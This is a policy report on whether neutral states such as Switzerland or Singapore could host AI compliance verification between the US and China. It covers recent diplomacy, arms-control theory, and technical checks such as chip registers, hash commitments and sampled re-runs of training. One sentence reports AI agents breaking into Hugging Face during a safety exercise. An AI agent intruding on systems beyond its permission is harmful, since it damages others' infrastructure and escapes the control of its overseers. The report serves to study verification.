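# Neutral Third Countries as Hosts for AI Compliance Verification

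## What a neutral host would do, and where US–China talks stand

Compliance verification in artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether developers have kept their promises to limit what they build. American and Chinese companies make the most capable AI systems, and their governments compete for the lead. If the two countries ever agreed on safety limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model, somebody would have to check both sides and report to both. One proposal is to give that job to a body in a third country. Switzerland and Singapore are the obvious candidates. Switzerland has a long record of neutrality and will host a global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and Singapore does business with both powers.

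A developer that accepts a limit fears that its rival will also sign but then cheat by training a forbidden model at a site nobody inspects. It also fears that inspectors will leak its secrets, because proof of compliance tends to be in the material AI companies guard most closely: the training records, the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself). An inspector can count missiles in a silo without learning how to build one, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has taken the product. Giving inspectors more access therefore eases the fear of cheating but worsens the fear of leaks.

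Both fears have a basis in current disputes. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Trump administration officials, US security agencies and American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models, which means training their own products on the American models' answers. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Chinese developers have reason to worry that Washington would learn from an inspection of their data centres which chips they hold and where the next export control would hurt most.

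An attestor is a body that checks whether an AI developer keeps a commitment and reports the result without revealing the developer's secrets. Similarly, a financial auditor publishes an opinion on a company's ledgers but not the ledgers themselves. The attestor's report could be just a yes or a no. This would protect the secrets, but a government told only "yes" about its rival would have to judge that answer almost entirely by its opinion of the attestor.

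### Four roles for a third country

The term "neutral host" conflates four roles that different countries could fill. The host state provides the location for the attestor's offices, staff or computers. A sponsor state funds the attestor, sets it up or vouches for it, and may also host it. A country can also lend inspectors and engineers whom neither rival employs. Finally, a country, or one of its judges or officials, can serve as the appointing authority, which names the attestor's members when the two sides cannot agree on them.

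Different parties can do these jobs, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Austria hosts the agency's headquarters in Vienna but has no special say in its findings. The member states fund the agency jointly, its inspectors come from dozens of countries, and a board that includes both the United States and China appoints its director general.

Washington and Beijing can put pressure on each job in a different way. A location depends on supplies from abroad, so if the attestor needs a room full of advanced American chips, the US government can refuse to license the export. President Donald Trump went further at a briefing on 20 November 2026. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties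 for those that try. A plan that needs an American company to build a verification site in Geneva or Singapore would have to overcome that opposition, although a remark at a briefing is not a rule.

Either power can put pressure on a sponsor by threatening its trade and alliances, without acting against the attestor itself. Staff are vulnerable through their passports, bank accounts and future careers, and an intelligence service can try to recruit them individually. An appointing authority needs almost no physical resources, so it is hard to disable by cutting off supplies, but a single official is easy to lobby and a committee that includes both rivals can deadlock. A country that is a poor choice for one job might therefore be a good choice for another. For example, a state that could never obtain the chips may still be able to pick a chairman whom both sides accept.

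### Neutrality in law and in practice

The international law of neutrality sets out what a state outside an armed conflict must and must not do. Its core dates from the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not let the warring parties move troops or munitions across its territory, and it may not supply them with arms itself. If it restricts private exports of war material, it must restrict them equally for both sides. In return, the warring parties must not violate its territory.

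These rules apply when states are at war, and the United States and China are at peace. A country that certified one rival's data centres, or refused to, would therefore break no rule of neutrality, but it also could not cite such a rule to resist a demand from either government. The full set of duties would apply only in a war, which would itself endanger an AI agreement.

In peacetime, neutrality policy matters most. It covers what a state chooses to do beyond the legal rules so that others believe in its neutrality, such as deciding whether to join another power's economic sanctions or whose fighter jets to buy. A new government can reverse these decisions, and their value depends on how Washington and Beijing interpret them.

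A bridging state, such as Singapore, keeps working relations with both the United States and China without formally claiming neutrality. It may cooperate militarily with one while trading heavily with the other. It is useful because both powers would lose something if they fell out with it. This assurance rests on their interests rather than on a legal status, and it can fade as those interests change.

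Any host state, whatever its standing, can offer one binding protection: a headquarters agreement, which is a treaty granting an organisation immunities. Under the usual terms, the host's police and courts may not enter the premises without consent and may not search or seize the archives, and staff have immunity for their official acts. The archives clause matters most here because it commonly covers documents the organisation holds as well as those it owns. A developer's confidential records could therefore have the same protection as the attestor's own files, provided the drafters make clear that the clause covers data on servers.

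The treaty binds only the host state. An American licensing office could still withhold chips, China could still bar an inspector from entering, and a foreign intelligence service could still break into the network. A private auditing firm might also not qualify for one, since states generally write these agreements for international organisations.

### From Geneva to the White House

An attestor needs a commitment to check, and the US and Chinese governments have so far produced very little that would qualify. Their first formal talks on AI took place on neutral ground in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where envoys met behind closed doors to set out their national approaches to the technology (Keaten, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Associated Press). The meeting went badly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary,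 MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander do not fault the venue, but meeting in Switzerland evidently did not prevent the drift.

Also in 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side thought the rule sensible for itself and said so on a shared occasion, so neither's restraint depended on the other's. Such a promise doesn't need an attestor because, at least in theory, neither party would behave differently on learning that the other had broken it.

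Talks resumed under Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

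Specialists in Washington then disagreed about what the dialogue was for, which affects whether anyone needs an attestor. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking too much. They proposed that technical experts from each government exchange test methods and safety techniques without bargaining, and that each side act in parallel for its own reasons. Red lines might follow once the parties had rebuilt some trust.

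If the two governments take that advice, an attestor could wait years for its first assignment. The advice looks like a sound judgment of what Washington and Beijing would accept in 2026, and events since July have mostly supported it. It is less useful for limits that could put a developer at a disadvantage. Developers benefit from testing their models for faulty code whatever their rivals do, but one that halts a training run falls behind unless its rival halts too, and it will want to know whether the rival has.

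On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Business Times reported that the American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, despite the earlier talks in Geneva. Three days later, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for considerably more. He wanted governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments.

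Neither government took up the idea in public. Roytburg reported that Trump posted that he wanted to leave the subject where it was and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. The Business Times reported that China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering".

Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced two modest results. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, and agreed on a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which match almost word for word, though the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree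 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in its working groups.

The channel runs directly between the two governments, and no third country carries the messages or vouches for them. Its working details were still unsettled in the autumn. Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

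Triolo added that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An honest report of how an agent escaped may reveal something about how its developer built and guarded it, so the fear of leaks applies here too, on a smaller scale. A third party could in principle help by confirming to each government that the other had not hidden an incident. The September texts, as quoted, leave this to the two governments.

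### Shenzhen and after

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) gathering. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, a rule that also bears on Singapore's prospects as a host.

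Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to the official account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In his APEC remarks, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also favoured cooperation, but its account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The published accounts do not make clear whether the new AI dialogue held its own session in Shenzhen.

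On 20 November, after the talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two have yet to decide which operations count as major.

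The military pledge would be a nearly hopeless first assignment for an attestor. It covers armed forces, not developers, its key term is undefined, and the evidence is inside command systems that neither military is likely to open to outsiders.

Trump's own announcement, also on 20 November, might lead to something more practical. He told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement is compatible with his attack on global regulation a day earlier, because he objects to rules that the whole world writes and may not object to a deal between two leaders. A bilateral deal needs someone to verify compliance as much as a global one does, which could give a third country a role, but "the two of us" does not suggest that Trump is looking for a Swiss or Singaporean partner.

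The choice of venues supports this. The leaders' meetings of 2026 took place in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and a fourth is due at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). When the two sides used a third country, they went to South Korea, where they reached their trade truce in October 2025 and where Bessent and He met shortly before the Beijing summit. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, so Beijing does not insist on neutral soil for a negotiation. But hosting a few days of talks is a much smaller service than guarding both sides' secrets for years, so the Korean meetings are little evidence of whom Beijing would trust with those secrets.

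Two existing groups would be poor substitutes for a new body because each leaves out either the United States or China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024, began without China, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 29 member countries, but according to Roytburg, none is a major Western democracy.

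As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no publicly known agreement on AI with a verification clause. Outside checking is advancing somewhat faster within the United States. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The six companies at the meeting (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are all American. The audits may get developers used to outside scrutiny, but Beijing would have little reason to believe an auditor chosen and paid by an American company.

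## Theory: when rivals believe a neutral third party

A company's own auditor risks losing a client if it reports a violation, which gives rivals a reason to doubt its findings. A neutral host should remove that reason. However, political scientists have studied third parties for decades, mostly in arms control and peace talks, and one of their better-known findings is that rivals may trust a neutral mediator's word less than a biased one's.

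### The transparency–security trade-off

Two rivals in an arms race could save most of the money they spend on it by agreeing to stop early, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state can settle its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, but holds back because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without weakening the inspected state, a tension Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

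Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. In each round, the potential cheat chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to start arming. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. With the notation slightly condensed, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

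The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and the bracketed term is the chance that cheating is discovered, because monitors catch it or the new weapons appear. On the right, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ discounts the future.

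Better monitoring raises τ, so the temptation to cheat sets a minimum level of openness. The trade-off sets a maximum, because beyond some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection scheme will work. If openness did no harm, there would be no maximum, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm, which is closer to the American and Chinese case, and the main results still hold.

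Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the obstruction to the risk that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein's security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not examine the programmes without exposing his security arrangements. The inspectors worked for UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, so Iraq already had a third-party monitor, at least nominally.

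Some arms are much easier to limit than others. Between the world wars, the great powers capped the number of battleships without any inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction. They failed to cap air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. AI looks more like the aircraft, since satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether a training run inside it is forbidden. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which governments want to restrain military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman add that the trade-off is worst where the inspected item sits beside other secrets, as it does with AI.

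The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

An attestor that reports only a verdict would do for a whole country roughly what that sensor did for one factory gate. In their conclusion, Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor of this kind with full access. In their model, this raises τ while the rival learns nothing it could use in a conflict. They require each side to believe both that the monitor would report a violation and that its rival has not penetrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

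This plausibly extends their theory, but they did not prove it, since their model contains no third party. If rival spies have some chance of infiltrating the attestor, part of the original danger returns. The danger might even be greater than before, because an attestor that inspected every leading developer would be a more valuable target than any one of them.

### Biased and neutral mediators

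In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, and Galtieri dismissed it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin brought Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, a similar warning about a NATO ground invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, traces the difference to the messengers' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain and would have said the same if Britain had been bluffing. Russia favoured Serbia and had no reason to frighten it into needless concessions. (Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat mattered little.)

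A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war faces the same problem as Haig. Suppose she learns that one side is probably bluffing. If she tells the other side, it will offer less, and the risk of war will rise. If she says the opponent is ready to fight, it will offer more, and the risk will fall. She therefore has reason to give the same warning whatever she has learned, and a listener who understands this will ignore her.

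Let β be how much the mediator cares about the disputed issue on behalf of the side she is advising, where 0 means she is neutral and 1 means she cares as much as that side does. In Kydd's model, she tells the truth only if β falls between two limits. Below the lower limit she exaggerates the danger of war, and above the upper limit she plays it down to spare that side a concession it ought to make. With the values used in Kydd's figures, his formulas give limits of roughly 0.8 and 1.4.

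Both limits are proportional to how much the mediator would lose if talks failed. A mediator who would lose little needs only a slight bias to be honest. The mediator's eagerness for a deal therefore causes the problem, and neutrality does nothing to offset it.

An attestor could easily have the same eagerness, though it would mislead in a different way. A host state that has staked its prestige on an agreement, or an inspector whose job depends on it, has a motive to overlook a violation that might end the agreement. Kydd's argument otherwise applies only partly to inspection, because his model is limited to information about resolve, meaning a party's willingness to fight, which cannot be observed directly. Inspectors use logs and measurements that others can check, so trust in their reports depends less on their motives. An attestor that releases only a verdict loses this advantage because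 others cannot check the evidence behind it.

Choosing a biased third party can work in mediation, but it works poorly in verification. Washington would readily believe a pro-American attestor's report that a Chinese laboratory was complying, because that attestor would have been glad to report a violation. For the same reason, Beijing would not let the attestor near the laboratory, and would not believe its favourable reports on American ones. A mediator can succeed by persuading one side, whereas an attestor needs both sides to believe it and let it in. Pairing inspectors from each camp might help, although the commission that supervised the Korean armistice had roughly that design and often split its votes.

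The evidence on mediators is suggestive at best. Kydd cites Patrick Regan, who found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, though this may be because neutral parties take on harder cases. He also cites Christopher Gelpi, who found that in crises between 1918 and 1988, a challenger allied to the mediator tended to do worse, as one would expect if biased mediators win concessions from their allies. Kydd concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which could have used threats and rewards instead of persuasion.

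Mediators may also have sources of credibility other than bias. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that democratic mediators have more to lose from deception because their media are more likely to expose it. By this argument, a free press makes a host more credible. The effect would be smaller for an attestor than for a mediator, since reporters would struggle to expose a false verdict when the records behind it are sealed.

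### Delegating to an independent body

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) treats international organisations as tools that states use for their own ends, and identifies centralisation and independence as the properties that make them useful.

Centralisation means having a standing organisation with its own staff and procedures. A centralised attestor would have the same people apply the same tests in both countries, so neither government could complain that its developers were tested more strictly. Independence means that the organisation can act without asking its members to approve each step. A government may accept actions from an independent body that it would never accept directly from its rival. For example, a Chinese developer that could not admit an American official might let an employee of a joint body look at the same records.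 Abbott and Snidal also argue that organisations can represent a wider community of states and help enforce international commitments. A finding against a great power might then carry more weight than an accusation from its competitor.

Independence also reduces the problem of the over-eager mediator, because an attestor has less reason to hide bad news if its budget and its inspectors' careers would survive the collapse of the agreement. Sponsors could pay several years' money in advance, and an appointing authority could give the inspectors long fixed terms. These measures would offer little protection against a determined great power. States that create an organisation can also cut its funding or withdraw, and they would be most tempted to do so just after it had reported one of them for cheating.

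### What a clean report is worth

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a government believes, before any inspection, that there is an 80% chance its rival's developers are complying. In 1,000 such cases, 800 developers would be honest and 200 would be cheating. The attestor flags 90% of the cheats and mistakenly flags 5% of the honest developers. It therefore clears 760 honest developers and 20 cheats. Of the 780 clean reports, 760 are correct, so a clean report raises the government's belief in compliance from 80% to about 97%.

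Now suppose the host state replaces half of the attestor's 220 flags with clean reports, for 90 of the 180 flagged cheats and 20 of the 40 flagged honest developers. In total, 780 honest developers and 110 cheats then get clean reports, so a clean report raises belief only to about 88%. If the host suppresses every flag, all 1,000 developers get clean reports and belief stays at 80%, the same as with no inspection.

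Suspicion alone can do the same damage. If the government thinks the host is equally likely to publish everything or suppress everything, a clean report again raises belief to only about 88%. Even an honest host would then lose more than half its value.

A host could also err in the other direction, by leaning towards the government that reads the reports and adding false flags.

| Host's conduct | Belief in compliance after a clean report | Chance that a flagged developer cheated |
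|---|---|---|
| Publishes every verdict | 97% | 82% |
| Suppresses half of all flags | 88% | 82% |
| Suppresses every flag | 80% | No flags appear |
| Adds false flags, so that 30% of honest conduct draws one | 97% | 43% |

The last row shows the partisan inspector again. Its clean reports are as reliable as an honest attestor's, but most of the developers it flags are innocent. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

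The calculation overstates the value of a host that suppresses flags. Halving the published flags cuts the effective detection rate from 90% to 45%, and a developer who knew this would be more tempted to cheat, so the starting belief of 80% should fall too. The host would also probably suppress flags selectively, most often those against whichever power could hurt it most. If that power were China, the United States would learn almost nothing from clean reports on Chinese developers, while China could still rely on clean reports on American ones.

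### Applying the models to a real host

These models are most useful for identifying what could go wrong. They show that a leak and a suppressed finding are different failures, and that a host can be safe against one but vulnerable to the other. They also show why a country's enthusiasm for an agreement may not qualify it to certify compliance.

They are weaker on whether there will be an agreement to certify. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully design its enforcement. Vaynman herself has since looked beyond the trade-off to domestic political change, which a neutral host cannot control. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty from a new leader, social unrest or other such change can make arms control possible.

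The models also treat a third party as a single actor with known motives. A real attestor might have offices in Switzerland, funding from Singapore and inspectors from a dozen countries, and pressure on any one of these could corrupt the verdict. The worked example assumes a suppression rate, but Washington and Beijing would have to estimate it from how the host, and earlier bodies like the attestor, behaved when honest reporting was against their interests.

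## Verification designs: which parts could sit in a third country

A host state can suppress or leak only what passes through its territory, so its influence over a verdict depends on how much of the checking happens there. In the published designs, much of the checking has to happen elsewhere.

Three verification designs are detailed enough for their parts to be sorted by location. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report led from the University of Oxford, explains how a state could prove what its computers had done without revealing the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available tools and estimates how soon each could be ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025)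 is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps), so that nobody builds AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so.

Some entries in the last column of this table are possibilities that the designs leave open, not proposals in them.

| Part of the checking | Where it can happen | What a third country could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, fitting cameras and seals | The developer's data centres | Inspectors |
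| Recording network traffic | The developer's data centres | An independent recording device |
| Re-running samples of the work | A site both sides trust | The site and its staff |
| Storing the full training records | With the developer, encrypted | One of the decryption keys |
| Keeping registers, planning inspections | Anywhere | A headquarters |
| Ruling on disputes | Anywhere | Panel members, or someone to appoint them |

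### At the developer's own site

Verification starts with chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy code and data. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

Under the draft treaty, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues point to the precedent of nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

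Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for, so one remedy is to restrict what they can do. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange large updates, while answering users' questions takes far fewer chips and sends out little except text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors would check the cabling without needing to read the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could be ready in under a year.

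If this worked well, it would weaken the case for a neutral site, because the check would expose no secrets for the site to protect. But Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across slow connections could defeat the limit, and that the limit might also block legitimate work with images and video.

The alternative is to record what the chips do and check the record later. In one scheme from Harack and colleagues, equipment in the data centre's network keeps a full log for the developer and sends the rival only a stream of cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data, usually with a hash function. The string does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the data later. This ties the developer to one account of its work before it knows which parts anyone will check.

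Logging every exchange between chips would be impractical, so the recorders would cover what enters and leaves each group of chips, or the whole building. If neither side trusts the other's recorder, each could install its own. Harack and colleagues suggest adding another from a credible third party, so that everyone is alerted if the records don't match. A neutral country could supply that recorder without hosting anything.

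A third country could also supply inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which an inspector reads the code once, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work and measures their power use. After that, the inspector monitors only the power readings and asks to see the code again if the readings change. Reading the code is the risky step for the developer, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a neutral party might do it, for example inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home.

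The draft treaty would instead require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility for any training run above 10^22 operations, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verifying compliance for themselves.

### The mutually verified data centre

Somebody eventually has to compare the commitments with the real data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a mutually verified data centre, a computing site that both rivals inspect, monitor and jointly control. Its machines would use confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide data even from the machine's operator and let outsiders confirm which program is running. Both sides would review the program before it ran.

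The inspecting side also has secrets at this site. It may want to test a rival's model with questions about weapons, for example, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. Neither side would therefore be comfortable with a site on the other's soil, where the host could seize the building by force, decide which equipment and staff may enter, and monitor the signals that leave. Foreign guards, like those at an embassy, do not remove these powers. Harack and colleagues conclude that a neutral state, meaning one not strongly aligned with either side, might be one of the best options overall. They do not name a candidate in their account of the site.

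In their design, the neutral host adds a second layer of protection to joint control, under which nothing enters or leaves the site unless both sides agree. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory devices unilaterally, in case of an attack. They do not discuss the risk that a developer about to fail a check could use this right to stop it. However, the commitments would survive elsewhere, so another site could repeat the work.

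Harack and colleagues suggest having several sites in different countries, partly so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut down its site. Switzerland and Singapore could then both host sites instead of competing to be the only one. A developer that failed a check in Geneva could ask for a second one in Singapore, so a host that suppressed or invented a finding would risk being caught.

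They also argue that hosting gives a state little diplomatic or military power, apart from the risk to the data on the site. That risk is large because the site would be a tempting target, including for the host's own intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart define their version, a "mutually trusted data center", as one that all parties are confident will not leak. By that definition, a neutral location helps only if it makes the site more secure or easier to trust.

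Automated tests may give unclear answers, so Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine selected material inside the site. An assessor would send out only a yes or no (one bit) for each judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the fence. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most circumstances.

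### One check from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations, and a Chinese developer declares a run just within the limit. Combining the designs gives a five-step check of that declaration.

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints, together with the data and settings needed to repeat each stretch of work. It deposits a hash of each item with the attestor and the American government.
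2. The attestor picks some stretches at random.
3. The developer encrypts the records for those stretches and sends them to the neutral site. Machines there recalculate the hashes, and a mismatch shows that somebody has changed the records.
4. The site's chips start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each stretch, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The site releases a yes or a no and deletes the data.

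The amount of computing this takes depends on how much of the run the attestor repeats. For example, a site with 750 H100 chips would have cost about $23 million at the 2025 price above. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. If the chips achieve 40% of that, the site performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| Share of the run repeated | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
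|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4 days | About 1 hour |
| 1% | About 39 days | About 9 hours |
| 100% | Nearly 11 years | About 39 days |

The site could therefore make about 90 checks a year at the 0.1% level on runs of 10^26 operations, but only nine at the 1% level. Under a much lower limit, such as the one in the draft treaty, it could repeat an entire run in less than six weeks.

Whether repeating 0.1% of the work is enough depends on how much of its records a developer has invented. A developer that secretly used its chips for a forbidden run must invent other work to account for the chips' time. Suppose its records contain 10,000 stretches of equal size. If it invented 10% of them, the attestor would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one invented stretch by repeating ten (0.1%). If it invented only 1%, the chance would fall to about 10%, and the attestor would have to repeat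 100 stretches to raise it to about 64%.

If the training run were divided into 100,000 shorter stretches, the same four days of computing would cover 100 stretches instead of ten and would catch the 1% cheat about 63% of the time. But the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, 100,000 checkpoints would fill 200 petabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

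A passed check shows that the sampled work was real, but not that the developer did nothing else. To check for that, the attestor has to add up all the verified work and confirm that too little chip time is left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The totals are hard to reconcile because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In their example, a developer reports a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the attestor accepts such gaps as normal, a developer could hide prohibited work in them.

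The accounting also fails if the developer owns uncounted chips. A neutral site therefore cannot make up for a bad inspection in Texas or Inner Mongolia, because its findings depend on chip counts that inspectors made inside the country under suspicion, which controls their visas, travel and access to buildings.

Small rounding differences in hardware can also make it hard to repeat a training run exactly, and Harack and colleagues warn that a developer might hide information in digits that look like rounding noise. Different types of chip may round differently, so a site that checked models trained on Huawei's chips would probably need Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. It would then depend on both China and the United States for supplies, and the Nvidia chips could require a US export licence.

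### Records, headquarters and disputes

A neutral vault for the developers' full records may be unnecessary. The hashes reveal almost nothing, so Washington, Beijing and the attestor can each keep a copy. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of the records themselves, in some possible futures, to that of the locations of nuclear weapons, so it would be safer to leave the records with the developer in encrypted form and move only the sampled parts. A developer could destroy its records, but it would then be unable to provide a requested sample, and the agreement could treat that as a failed check.

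A third country could instead hold an encryption key. Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts everything leaving a data centre with keys from both rivals, so that neither can read a copy alone, and they mention a variant in which neutral parties hold further keys. Holding a key would take almost no computing power, but it would let the country veto access, so both rivals would have to trust it not to use the veto to benefit one side.

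The headquarters is the easiest part to move, as the nuclear agency in Vienna suggests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body to keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The article that sets up the body does not specify a seat. But the body would have to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates about compliance, without filtering. The main exception is the models themselves, which other countries could not obtain without the owner's permission. The body would therefore not be an attestor in the sense used here, even if it were based in Geneva.

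Resolving disputes is the strongest reason to add a neutral party to the draft treaty. The treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus, including whether to order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Read literally, this rule lets either country veto an inspection of itself. A neutral chair with a casting vote, or a panel of judges from other countries, could break the deadlock without needing any advanced chips.

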